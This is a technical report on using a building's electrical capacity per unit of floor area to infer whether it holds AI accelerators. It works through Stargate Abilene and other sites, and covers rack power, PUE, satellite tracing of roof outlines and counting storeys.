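# Megawatts per floor area as an external indicator of AI accelerator deployment

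## What megawatts per floor area measures

A data center is a building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Many data centers hold ordinary servers, which run websites, company databases and cloud storage. Others hold accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as an NVIDIA GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. The two kinds of data center can look much the same from outside. An analyst working at a distance sees a large windowless building in satellite images and may find a permit or utility record that states how much power it can take. The analyst can't see the chips, and so has to infer what they can about them from the building and its power capacity.

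Dividing a building's electrical capacity by its floor area gives its power density. Accelerators draw far more power than ordinary servers in the same space, so a building full of them should have a higher power density. The size of the difference depends partly on what the analyst counts as "power" and "floor area", and people in the industry use both terms loosely.

### The terms

Computers in a data center sit in metal cabinets called racks. An NVIDIA AI rack is a little over 2 meters tall, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI. Rack density is the electrical power one rack draws, in kilowatts.

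An analyst can measure a data centre's floor area in three ways. Data hall area covers only the rooms that hold the racks. Gross floor area is the total over all storeys, including electrical rooms, cooling plant, corridors and offices. The building footprint is the ground area the building covers as seen from above, and it is the easiest to get from a satellite image. The footprint is about equal to the gross floor area in a one-storey building and about a third of it in a three-storey building.

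IT power is the capacity available to computing, storage and network equipment. Operators often estimate it from the capacity of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that bridges grid failures, and Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) defines it as UPS capacity. This method is becoming less reliable. Loizeau's *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (2026) reports that some builders of AI sites now reserve UPS cover for storage, networking and control systems and leave the accelerators without it. At such a site, UPS capacity would be well below IT power.

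Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, electrical losses and everything else on site. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, a metric the industry group The Green Grid introduced in 2007. Operators usually report PUE for energy used over a year. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), based on the Uptime Institute's survey of operators, reports a 2026 average of 1.52 on that basis. Loizeau gives about 1.1 to 1.2 for liquid-cooled AI sites. The relevant measure for capacity is peak PUE, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It tends to be higher than the annual figure because engineers size cooling plant for the hottest hour of the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power at the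 large AI sites Epoch tracks.

Capacity also differs from average power draw. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 of the largest American data centers and defines capacity as the maximum load that the electrical infrastructure can deliver, including cooling and losses. To estimate actual consumption, it multiplies capacity by 0.58 in its central scenario and by 0.48 to 0.70 in the others. The average draw calculated from a building's electricity bill can therefore be about half the capacity listed on its permit, even when both figures are correct.

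Building power density means facility power capacity divided by gross floor area, unless stated otherwise. Guidi and colleagues also use this definition. One kilowatt per square meter (kW/m²) equals 1 MW per 1,000 m², or 92.9 watts per square foot (W/ft²), the unit most American documents use.

### One building, six densities

A hypothetical two-storey building has a footprint of 10,000 m², a gross floor area of 20,000 m² and data halls covering a total of 8,000 m². Its IT power is 40 MW and its peak PUE is 1.3, so its facility power is 52 MW. Applying the central factor from Guidi and colleagues gives an average draw of about 30.2 MW. All results in the table are this report's own calculations.

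| Definition | Calculation | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power over data-hall area | 52 MW ÷ 8,000 m² | 6.5 kW/m² (604 W/ft²) |
| Facility power over footprint | 52 MW ÷ 10,000 m² | 5.2 kW/m² (483 W/ft²) |
| IT power over data-hall area | 40 MW ÷ 8,000 m² | 5.0 kW/m² (465 W/ft²) |
| Facility power over gross floor area (building power density) | 52 MW ÷ 20,000 m² | 2.6 kW/m² (242 W/ft²) |
| IT power over gross floor area | 40 MW ÷ 20,000 m² | 2.0 kW/m² (186 W/ft²) |
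| Average draw over gross floor area | 30.2 MW ÷ 20,000 m² | 1.5 kW/m² (140 W/ft²) |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, although both describe the same building. The most likely mistake is to measure the footprint from a satellite image, miss the second storey, and compare 5.2 kW/m² (483 W/ft²) with reference buildings whose densities are calculated from gross floor area. The building then looks twice as dense as it is. A figure from a design brochure can also make the density look too high, since 5.0 kW/m² (465 W/ft²) is correct for the data hall, but the hall covers less than half of the floor area.

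### Why accelerators should raise the ratio

Training or running a large AI model spreads one calculation over many chips that constantly exchange data, so builders pack the chips close together to make the exchange fast. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a copper backplane inside the rack that connects every GPU to every other through nine trays of switches, so that the 72 work as a single unit. Each GPU can move up to 1,800 gigabytes a second over these links, compared with up to 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second through the network card that connects it to other racks. An operator who spread the same GPUs over ten half-empty racks would lose the backplane and much of the fast communication the rack is designed to provide.

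All that power ends up as heat in a small space, which is why these racks need liquid cooling. Epoch AI puts the cross-section of an NVL72 rack at around 0.5 m² and the power of its processors at over 100 kW, compared with a common 10 kW per rack in data centers without AI. Power per unit of rack cross-section is therefore about 200 kW/m² (18,600 W/ft²), compared with about 20 kW/m² (1,860 W/ft²) without AI (own arithmetic, assuming racks of equal size). The gap is much smaller for a whole building, because the floor area includes aisles and plant rooms.

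Power per conventional rack has changed slowly. Loizeau gives 5 to 20 kW as the usual design range for company and rented data halls. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 28% of sites reported a typical rack of 4–5 kW, which has been the most common answer for more than a decade. The average passed 11 kW for the first time, up from 9 kW in 2025, mostly because of a few new sites with typical racks above 30 kW. Without those sites, the average is 7.8 kW. About 76% of sites have no rack at 30 kW or above. Uptime Institute reports from the same survey that the typical rack is 50 kW or more at only 3% of sites.

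These percentages count a company's server room the same as a campus of several hundred megawatts, so they are a poor guide to where most of the world's computing power is. *What is Going on with Rack Density?*, a blog post by the vendor Upsite Technologies, reports a much higher average from another survey, 27 kW per rack in 2026 among members of the trade association AFCOM, up from 16 kW in 2025. The two surveys reach different operators, and a few very dense sites can easily move an average, as the Uptime figures with and without them show. The distribution is more useful here than either average.

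Dense racks are not always used for AI. Donnellan and colleagues found that databases and other business software were the main reason for dense racks below 50 kW. AI training and scientific computing were the main reasons only above that level.

For accelerators, the manufacturer's own documents are the best source. The table sets them beside the conventional range.

| Rack | Power | Basis of the figure | Source |
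|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5–20 kW | Usual design range | Loizeau |
| Four DGX B300 systems | about 56 kW | Rack consumption in a reference design | NVIDIA |
| GB200 NVL72 | 125 kW | Power reserved for the rack | NVIDIA |
| GB300 NVL72 | up to 142 kW | Full rack requirement | NVIDIA |
| Eight DGX Rubin NVL8 systems | about 225 kW | Rack consumption in a reference design | NVIDIA |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | Thermal design power at the highest GPU setting | NVIDIA |

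For Vera Rubin, the generation after GB300, the server maker Supermicro sizes cooling for the same 227 kW in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. A still denser rack is due in the second half of 2027. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in March 2025 that it would draw 600 kW, as reported in DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. That figure is a forecast made more than two years before the rack is due. At NVIDIA's 2026 trade fair, Huang showed the rack's boards, with up to 144 of the new Rubin Ultra accelerators in one system, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026).

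The 56 kW rack in the table holds current accelerators but draws less than half as much power as a GB200 rack. NVIDIA's reference designs also allow fewer systems per rack where power or cooling is limited. An older hall refitted for AI may therefore hold thousands of accelerators at rack densities far below the headline figures, and its building power density would be lower too.

A rack's power figure can also mean different things. NVIDIA defines thermal design power as a level for planning, "not a prediction of observed workload power". In tests with AI models answering queries, NVIDIA reserved 136 kW for a Vera Rubin rack, then cut this to 101 kW with software that shares spare power among racks. NVIDIA's three figures for this rack therefore range from 101 to 227 kW. The planning figure is the right one to compare with a permit, which sets the most a site may draw, but a lower figure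 suits a comparison with an electricity bill.

The same distinction applies to a whole site. In an example from NVIDIA, a data center takes 100 MW from the grid. Cooling and other facility overhead use 20 MW, and 10 MW is lost in the racks. Another 10 MW goes unused for AI because of failures, restarts and pauses to save progress, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. If the racks' losses count as IT power, the peak PUE is 1.25 (own arithmetic), close to Epoch AI's 1.3.

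Support equipment adds to the racks' own power demand. For GB200 systems, NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 1.2 MW for a unit of eight racks, which works out to 150 kW per rack. That figure presumably covers the unit's switches and storage as well as its accelerators.

### Origin and users

Engineers first used watts per square foot to decide how much power and cooling to bring into a data hall, and they usually counted only the hall's area. Researchers later used floor space to estimate the electricity use of data centers when they had no access to the meters. Siddik and colleagues did this for the largest American data centers in 2018, according to Guidi and colleagues. An analyst looking for accelerators instead needs to get both power and area from independent records, and treats the density as a clue to the equipment inside.

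Guidi and colleagues treated the ratio cautiously. They found an average of about 1.6 kW/m² (149 W/ft²) and used it as a broad check on whether their capacity figures were plausible. They declined to define a large data center by a minimum floor area because newer AI sites can pack much more power into the same space.

Researchers who track AI computing are the most obvious users of the ratio today. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large AI data centers mainly from the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite images, and checks the result against permits and company statements. Floor area would give these researchers another check and a quick way to sort through buildings nobody has studied yet. Grid planners usually know how many megawatts a developer has requested, and could use the ratio to judge whether a building of that size could plausibly use that much power.

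A government checking compliance with an AI agreement would have a harder task, since an operator might want to hide what a building contains. The government would probably find the building, because large cooling systems make such sites hard to conceal from satellites, as Epoch AI points out. The ratio could then help it decide whether the building held accelerators and deserved an inspection.

The analyst first estimates the building power density that a hall of accelerators should produce, and the density that a hall of ordinary servers should produce, counting the floor area of the whole building. The analyst then measures the floor area from images and plans, establishes the electrical capacity from permits and utility records, and checks that both describe the same buildings at the same date. This check is easy to neglect for a site under construction, which may have its full roof area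 but only a fraction of its power. Next, the analyst compares the measured density with that of buildings whose contents are known, estimates how often other kinds of data center reach the same value, and looks for features of the site that could produce a false reading. The density can support a claim about accelerators only after these steps, and the claim should include a range that reflects the uncertainty in both measurements.

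## From rack power to building power density

The power of one rack leads to the expected density of a whole building in three steps. Dividing rack power by the data-hall area each rack takes up, including its share of the aisles, gives IT power per square meter of hall. Multiplying by the hall's share of gross floor area spreads that power over the electrical rooms, corridors and offices as well. Multiplying by peak PUE then adds cooling and losses:

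building power density = rack power ÷ hall area per rack × hall share × peak PUE

Builders seldom publish the hall area per rack or the share of gross floor area that halls cover, so the example below assumes 3 m² and 40%. The rack takes up less than 1 m², and the rest is mostly aisle. The example uses a peak PUE of 1.2, the default in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for hyperscalers (large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon). The cloud rack draws 10 kW. The AI rack draws 130 kW, the figure *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. All results are our own calculations.

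| Step | Cloud rack | AI rack |
|---|---|---|
| Rack power | 10 kW | 130 kW |
| Divided by 3 m² of hall per rack | 3.3 kW/m² (310 W/ft²) | 43.3 kW/m² (4,026 W/ft²) |
| Times a hall share of 0.4 | 1.3 kW/m² (124 W/ft²) | 17.3 kW/m² (1,610 W/ft²) |
| Times a peak PUE of 1.2 | 1.6 kW/m² (149 W/ft²) | 20.8 kW/m² (1,932 W/ft²) |

The cloud building has a calculated density of 1.6 kW/m² (149 W/ft²), which matches the average that Guidi and colleagues found for large American data centers. This match does not test the formula, because slightly wider aisles would have given a lower figure. The AI building is thirteen times denser because its racks draw thirteen times as much power and the other inputs are the same. If real buildings followed this calculation, power density would clearly distinguish AI buildings from cloud buildings.

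### A Stargate building worked backwards

Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight data center buildings in Texas. Crusoe develops it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the facility power of one building and chose 147 MW.

Epoch AI takes the floor area, 484,960 ft² (about 45,050 m²), from a blueprint in the permit documents. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 3 lists the same area and describes a single-storey data center, so no second floor is missing from the calculation. For Building 2, the department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) places four data halls and an administrative office inside a shell of that size, so the figure covers the whole building and not just the halls. The department lists 479,721 ft² for Building 5, about 1% less.

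Dividing 147 MW by 484,960 ft² gives 3.26 kW/m² (303 W/ft²; own arithmetic). This is about twice the average for large American data centers, but the formula predicted thirteen times that average. At the predicted 20.8 kW/m² (1,932 W/ft²), this one building would need about 937 MW, more than three quarters of the 1.2 GW that Crusoe plans for all eight buildings.

The racks must be spread thinly, as running the formula in reverse shows. Epoch AI's default peak PUE for operators other than hyperscalers is 1.4, which leaves 105 MW of IT power. Some of that goes to network switches, storage and ordinary servers, which Epoch AI accounts for with an "IT overhead" of 1.14, the ratio of total IT power to AI server power. Dividing by 1.14 leaves about 92 MW for accelerator racks, enough for roughly 700 at 130 kW each. Each rack then has about 64 m² of gross floor area, compared with 7.5 m² for a 10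 kW rack in the table's cloud building.

Two company statements support the rack count. Crusoe (2025) described each building as designed for up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Epoch AI notes that people in the industry usually mean individual GPUs by such phrases; 50,000 racks would draw 6.5 GW. At 72 GPUs per rack, 50,000 GPUs fill 694 racks, regardless of PUE or rack power. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* interprets as 103 MW of IT power per building. With 147 MW of facility power per building, the peak PUE would be about 1.43 (own arithmetic), close to the assumed 1.4.

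An AI rack draws 13 times as much power as a cloud rack. Support equipment raises that ratio by a factor of 1.14, and the higher peak PUE raises it by another 1.17, to about 17. But the AI rack also has about 8.5 times as much floor, so the building's power density is only about twice as high (own arithmetic).

However, 10 kW is probably too low for a hyperscaler's rack, which would make the predicted gap too large. Ontiveros and colleagues put Meta's racks in the tens of kilowatts and Google's usually above 40 kW. If the typical hyperscale rack drew 20 kW, the same formula would give a gap of a factor of 6.5 instead of 13, and the average building would have about 15 m² of floor per rack (own arithmetic). That is still less than a quarter of the floor per rack at Abilene.

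### Where the floor goes

At 3 m² each, 700 accelerator racks would take up about 2,100 m², less than 5% of the building's 45,000 m² of floor area. Spread over the four halls that the Building 2 filing lists, they come to about 175 per hall. That is close to the 156 racks, in six rows of 26, that Ontiveros and colleagues show in an ordinary data center room.

Some of the floor area goes to equipment beside the accelerators in the hall. The developer EdgeCore writes that air can't remove the heat of a rack above roughly 50 kW. The liquid cooling for denser racks usually relies on coolant distribution units, which pump the liquid to the chips and take up floor space. Technicians also need room to reach the pipes and move heavy racks in and out, so wider aisles are likely. Doubling the hall area to 6 m² per accelerator rack, as a rough allowance for the cooling units and wider aisles, brings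 the total to about 4,200 m².

The network, storage and CPU racks take up more room for their power than the accelerator racks do. An IT overhead of 1.14 leaves about 13 MW for them at Abilene. Assuming they draw 10 kW each, there are about 1,300 of them, nearly twice as many as the accelerator racks, and at 3 m² each they add 3,900 m². Together with the accelerator racks, they would occupy about 18% of the building (own arithmetic), which is far too little to explain 64 m² per rack.

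Floor loading probably explains little here. EdgeCore names heavier racks as a reason to change the structure of data centers, and a weak floor in an older building or on an upper storey might force an operator to space racks out. But a new single-storey building can have a slab designed for the load. Weight may be one reason the Abilene buildings have a single storey, which enlarges their footprint but doesn't add gross floor area.

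Most of the difference more likely comes from rooms outside the halls. The formula's fixed hall share wrongly scales electrical rooms with the number of racks, when their size depends on the megawatts they serve. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Microsoft building with an estimated 48 MW of IT power. It has five halls, each split into four pods, and every pod has its own generator, transformer, battery systems and switchgear. Each set of equipment serves about 2.4 MW (own arithmetic), whether the pod contains 240 racks at 10 kW or 18 at 130 kW. Switching from the 240 racks to the 18 would empty most of the hall but leave the electrical rooms as full as before.

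The formula can be corrected for this by assuming that the other floor grows in proportion to power. In the cloud example, each 10 kW rack has 3 m² of hall and 4.5 m² of other floor, or 0.45 m² of other floor per kilowatt. An NVL72 rack and its share of support equipment take about 148 kW, so they would need about 67 m² of other floor. The hall adds 3 m² for the accelerator rack and about 5 m² for the support racks, for a total of roughly 75 m². At a peak PUE of 1.4, the predicted density is 2.8 kW/m² (256 W/ft²), 1.7 times the cloud average (own arithmetic). The measured 3.26 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) is much closer to this than to 20.8 kW/m² (1,932 W/ft²).

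The corrected formula overcorrects in one respect, since offices and loading docks don't grow with megawatts. It also leaves out equipment placed outdoors. At Abilene the chillers stand around the buildings, and the filing for Building 5 lists "various mechanical and electrical enclosures on the site" separately from the building. Moving plant outdoors reduces the floor area without reducing the power, which may be why Abilene is somewhat denser than the corrected formula predicts. It also means that electrical rooms can't account for as much of the indoor area as in the cloud example, so some of the floor may be spare. The filings don't give the halls' share of the floor, but a floor plan with room outlines would show how much is plant and how much is empty hall.

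### Whether floor space limits the building

Abilene's builders did not save floor space by packing the racks more tightly or adding a second storey, and cost is a likely reason. Ontiveros and colleagues note that space in a data center costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment. The filing for Building 3 lists an estimated cost of $292 million for a structure of steel columns, framing and metal panels, while Epoch AI estimates about $3.9 billion for one complete building with its chips. The structure is therefore about 7.5% of the total, and halving the floor would save less than 4% (own arithmetic). The $292 million is a rough guide at best, because the state's cost entries don't all cover the same work. The entry for a later building at the site, also described as core and shell, is $6.3 billion.

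The Microsoft building gives a more direct test. Its 48 MW of IT power on about 250,000 ft² comes to 2.1 kW/m² (192 W/ft²), compared with 2.3 kW/m² (212 W/ft²) at Abilene, also calculated from IT power. If Microsoft filled the building with NVL72 racks and added the liquid cooling they need, the existing electrical supply would run about 320 of them, or one per 72 m² of floor (own arithmetic). The building would hold far fewer racks than before, but its power density would hardly change. The twofold gap is much smaller than the gap between racks mainly because the electrical and cooling design fixes how many megawatts a building can take, while the choice of rack mostly determines how many racks share that power.

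Older designs can differ by more than that twofold gap even within the same rack generation. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Google's buildings have over three times as much power per square foot as Meta's long-standing "H" design. Meta demolished one H building during construction and replaced it with a design for AI. The H design is limited by power rather than floor space, since an H building has plenty of room to spread out dense racks but too few megawatts for its size. An H building also takes about two years to build, compared with six or seven months for Google's.

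Spreading racks out lengthens the cables between them. Copper carries very fast signals only a couple of meters, and longer links need optical transceivers, which cost money and use power. The NVL72 keeps its fastest links inside the rack, so the distance between racks matters less. The network may still set a limit. Crusoe says the 50,000 GPUs in each building share a single network fabric, and the designers may have chosen the size of that fabric first and then supplied the power for it. Public sources don't establish which came first. Either way, the floor area seems to have followed from the other choices.

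### Which inputs matter most

Every input enters the formula as a multiplier or a divisor, so the input with the widest plausible range affects the result most. Hall area per rack and hall share combine into gross floor area per rack. The ranges below apply to buildings with accelerators, and the effects are this report's own calculations.

| Input | Plausible range | Change in predicted density |
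|---|---|---|
| Gross floor per rack | 7.5–64 m² | 8.5 times |
| Rack power | 56–227 kW | 4.1 times |
| Peak PUE | 1.2–1.4 | 1.17 times |
| IT overhead | 1.14–1.2 | 1.05 times |

The rack powers are NVIDIA's figures for four DGX B300 systems and for a Vera Rubin NVL72. The upper IT overhead compares the 150 kW per rack in NVIDIA's GB200 reference architecture with the 125 kW reserved for the rack itself. A better estimate of the floor area per rack therefore improves the result more than knowing the exact rack wattage. The two inputs are also linked, because a denser rack needs more electrical and cooling plant, which takes up floor area. A building is therefore unlikely to combine the highest rack power with the smallest floor area per rack.

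Working backwards from a measured building is safer. With a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the Abilene building would hold about 830 racks, with 54 m² of floor per rack. With GB300 racks at 142 kW, it would hold about 650, with 69 m² per rack. Neither change brings the floor area per rack close to that of a cloud building. The measured density depends mainly on the power estimate. Epoch AI's six estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, which gives 3.1 to 4.2 kW/m² (287 to 392 W/ft²), while differences in reported floor area change the result by only a few percent.

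### Denser racks

A more powerful rack can raise a building's power density or leave it unchanged. If an operator replaced Abilene's racks with 227 kW Vera Rubin racks and kept the same electrical supply, the building would hold about 400 of them and stay at 3.26 kW/m² (303 W/ft²). If the operator filled all 700 positions and expanded the supply to match, the density would rise to about 5.7 kW/m² (529 W/ft²). With the 600 kW rack that NVIDIA has announced for 2027, the building would hold about 150 racks at the current density, or 700 racks at 15 kW/m² (about 1,400 W/ft²), which would require about 680 MW (own arithmetic).

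Crusoe's next buildings at Abilene suggest that developers will build between these extremes. Crusoe (2026) announced two buildings for Microsoft, each with 336 MW of IT power, to support the rack densities of next-generation GPUs. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists one of them, Building 9, as a single-storey structure of 738,382 ft² (about 68,600 m²). Its IT power density is therefore 4.9 kW/m² (455 W/ft²), more than twice the 2.3 kW/m² (212 W/ft²) of the first eight buildings. A peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 would put the building power density at 5.9 to 6.9 kW/m² (546 to 637 W/ft²), around four times the average for large American data centers (own arithmetic). Filled with 227 kW racks, Building 9 would have about 53 m² of floor per rack, not much less than the older buildings have per 130 kW rack.

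Some of the increase comes from putting equipment in separate buildings. Baxtel's *Crusoe*, an industry directory listing, notes that the new buildings have separate central utility plants, whose floor area is not included in the 738,382 ft². The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation also lists a shared core building of 126,425 ft² at the same address. Counting the core with the two data center buildings lowers the IT power density to 4.5 kW/m² (419 W/ft²; own arithmetic), and adding the utility plants would lower it further. The new buildings would probably still be denser than the old ones, but a comparison needs to treat plant in separate buildings the same way for both.

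## Measuring the floor area

Texas publishes the floor area of the Abilene buildings in its construction filings, so analysts don't have to measure it. Where less or nothing is published, they have to pick out the data center buildings in an image, trace their roofs and work out how many floors are under each roof.

### Which roofs to count

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, notes the resemblance and gives sizes from a few thousand square feet to more than a million, so size alone doesn't settle the matter. Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

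- **External cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** a row of rectangular units along the building. They have no fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which tells them apart from the cooling units.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

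A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Outdoor fans, a substation, or backup generators can be missing or hidden at a real data center. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation, and an analyst could mistake that building for a small data hall. A substation next door may also serve somebody else. JLARC reports that all data centers have backup generators, but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI site near Atlanta, called Fairwater, where the grid is reliable enough for the GPUs to run without on-site generation.

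Comparing the building with a known one from the same operator can help in these cases. Epoch AI recognized Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, because they resembled one it had already identified in Indiana. Cooling, backup power and a grid connection identify a data center, but they don't show that it holds accelerators, since a large cloud data center needs them too.

The floor area total should exclude separate offices, guardhouses and plant buildings. Separate offices are usually much smaller than the data halls and stand near the entrance or the parking lot. The analyst should still record the area of the plant buildings, in case a comparison with another site requires adding it back. Offices inside the data center building count toward the total, because gross floor area includes them.

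### Tracing the outline

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 satellite images, 10 m per pixel | Cleared land and the rough size of a large building | Equipment beside a wall can blur into the roof |
| Commercial images, 50 cm per pixel | Walls, generators, substations, cooling towers | Cost |
| Commercial images, 30 cm per pixel or finer | Also the small fans on each chiller | Higher cost, fewer images |
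| OpenStreetMap, a public map drawn by volunteers | A finished outline of the building | New buildings may be missing |
| Permit drawings | Dimensions, sometimes for each floor | Plans can change before construction |

Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars in total. Google Earth's free images are sharper than Sentinel-2's, but the analyst can't choose the date.

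The coarse images can cause large errors in measured area. A square building of 45,000 m², about the size of one at Abilene, is 212 m on each side. If the analyst draws every wall one 10 m pixel too far out, each side becomes 232 m and the area becomes about 53,900 m², which is 20% too large. Drawing every wall one pixel too far in makes the area 18% too small. With 50 cm pixels, a one-pixel error changes the area by only 0.9% (own arithmetic).

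At 147 MW, the building's density is about 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²), but the error in the coarse image could lower that to 2.7 kW/m² (253 W/ft²) or raise it to 4.0 kW/m² (370 W/ft²). The percentage error is larger for smaller buildings. The median building in the sample of Guidi and colleagues has a floor area of 20,400 m², and drawing each wall of a square building that size one Sentinel-2 pixel too far out would add 30% to the measured area (own arithmetic).

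Errors in tracing different walls partly cancel if they are random, but the chillers around the Abilene buildings could push every edge outward on a 10 m Sentinel-2 image. Sentinel-2 can therefore show that a building exists and roughly when it was roofed, but the outline should come from a sub-meter image or a drawing. At that resolution, tracing adds much less uncertainty than the power estimate does.

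Even sharp images can lead to a smaller measurement error, because satellites often photograph a site at an angle, which shifts the roof sideways relative to the ground. For a building 19 m tall seen 20° from vertical, the shift is about 7 m. An analyst who follows the roof edge on one side and the foot of the wall on the other would overestimate the length of a 212 m building by about 3% (own arithmetic). Following the roof edge all the way round avoids this.

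Permit records make tracing unnecessary, but two filings can list the same floor. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation has a second filing for Building 3 at Abilene, which covers fitting out an office and data hall inside the shell and repeats the full 484,960 ft² (45,050 m²). Adding the two filings would double the building's calculated area and halve its calculated density.

### From footprint to gross floor area

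A roof outline gives the footprint, and multiplying that by the number of storeys gives a first estimate of gross floor area. Many data centers have one storey, but Microsoft's Fairwater buildings have two. Every GPU there is connected to every other, and stacking the racks on two floors shortens the cables between them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* adds that the second storey made it harder to run cables and coolant pipes and that the design had to deal with its weight.

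Expensive land is another reason to build upward. Data Center Frontier's *Vertical Data Centers*, an older trade report, describes a strong trend toward multi-storey data centers in Northern Virginia and Silicon Valley, and an 11-storey Facebook data center planned for Singapore. One storey is a reasonable first guess in rural Texas, but a poor one in Northern Virginia, Silicon Valley or Singapore.

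An analyst who misses a second storey doubles the calculated ratio, and the difference they are trying to detect is also about twofold. A two-storey cloud building with the average density of 1.6 kW/m² (149 W/ft²) would appear to have 3.2 kW/m² (297 W/ft²), nearly the same as an Abilene building full of accelerators. Counting a second storey that doesn't exist would halve the Abilene building's ratio to about that of an average cloud building (own arithmetic).

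On level ground, a building's height equals the length of its shadow times the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. Image vendors usually supply this angle with the image. Baxtel lists heights of 61.5 ft (18.7 m) and 26.5 ft (8.1 m) for the two data center buildings at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. With the sun at 45°, their shadows are as long as the buildings are tall, or about 37 and 16 pixels on an image with 50 cm pixels but less than two pixels on a Sentinel-2 image (own arithmetic).

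Converting height into storeys takes more care. At 4 m per floor, which is plausible for an office, the taller Wisconsin building would have four or five storeys, but it is presumably the two-storey one, with floors more than 9 m high. Rooftop equipment and screens can also lengthen the shadow. A second storey is unlikely if the building is low, but a tall building may still have only one.

Oblique photographs, taken from the street, a drone or an aircraft, show the walls, where doors, stair landings and rows of air vents at a second level suggest a second floor. Images taken during construction may be better still, because the steel frame can reveal an upper floor before the walls and roof hide it. Written records are the strongest evidence when they exist. A building permit may give the number of storeys, as the filing for Building 3 does, and the county assessor, who values property for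 tax, usually records the floor area, although assessor records can lag behind a new building.

Mezzanines, partial floors inside a taller room, are seldom visible from outside, and a permit may still list the building as single-storey. If a mezzanine covers a fifth of the floor, using the footprint alone makes the density 20% too high. A hall two storeys high causes the opposite error if the footprint is multiplied by the number of storeys, because the upper storey has no floor there.

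Outdoor equipment on a roof or in a yard adds no floor area, but an enclosed plant room on the roof does. Data Center Frontier reports that multi-storey buildings on tight sites may have to move power and cooling equipment from the yard into the building or onto the roof. Without floor plans, an analyst can't tell how much floor area the equipment takes up, but can note where it is.

### Building area and campus area

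News reports often give the area of the whole site, which is usually many times larger than that of its buildings. Epoch AI traced the edge of the cleared land at the Abilene campus on Sentinel-2 images and measured about 3.5 km², which matches the 875 acres that CoStar News (2025) reports. The eight data center buildings cover about 0.36 km², or 10% of the site.

Dividing their combined 1,176 MW by the campus area gives 0.33 kW/m² (31 W/ft²), a tenth of the building power density and about a fifth of the average for large American data centers (own arithmetic). By this measure, one of the best-known AI sites would look much less power-dense than an ordinary cloud building.

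The ratio between the two areas varies by site, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. Epoch AI also measured Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* gives both areas for Fairwater in Wisconsin, and Baxtel reports both for a Microsoft campus in Rome, Georgia, from an October 2026 filing. The percentages are this report's own calculations.

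| Site | Buildings | Land | Buildings as share of land | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 73,000 m² (main building) | 0.39 km² | 19% | Epoch AI |
| Rome (planned) | 154,000 m² | 1.41 km² | 11% | Baxtel |
| Stargate Abilene | 360,000 m² | 3.5 km² | 10% | Epoch AI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 111,000 m² | 1.27 km² | 9% | Tom's Hardware |

Epoch AI considers campus area the better measure of a data center's physical footprint because it includes the energy and cooling infrastructure. Developers who pay for scarce land use watts per acre, which rises with every storey they add. Building power density stays the same if each new storey adds power in proportion to its floor area.

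Companies don't always make clear in their announcements which area they mean. The Federation of American Scientists cites an announcement by the developer Khazna of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a "footprint" of 100,000 m². That could be the plot, the ground under the building or the total floor area. Tracing the roof and the edge of the cleared land on an image would show whether the figure matches the ground under the building or the plot.

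### Matching addresses to outlines

Tracing by hand works for a few sites but takes too long for hundreds. Guidi and colleagues used a computer to match the addresses of 675 large American data centers, from a list they acquired from Baxtel, to building outlines. They first converted each address into a point on the roof or at the center of the land parcel, since a point on the street would fall outside every building. They then picked the outline that contained the point from more than 64 million American building outlines in OpenStreetMap.

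They calculated the area of each outline on the curved surface of the Earth, because flat maps distort areas. The Mercator projection, which many web maps use, enlarges areas by about 41% at Abilene's latitude (own arithmetic).

As a last step, Guidi and colleagues checked aerial and satellite images of each point for large uniform buildings, several structures of similar size and visible electrical equipment. Where they had more than one area for a building, they preferred Baxtel's figure to the one from the outline.

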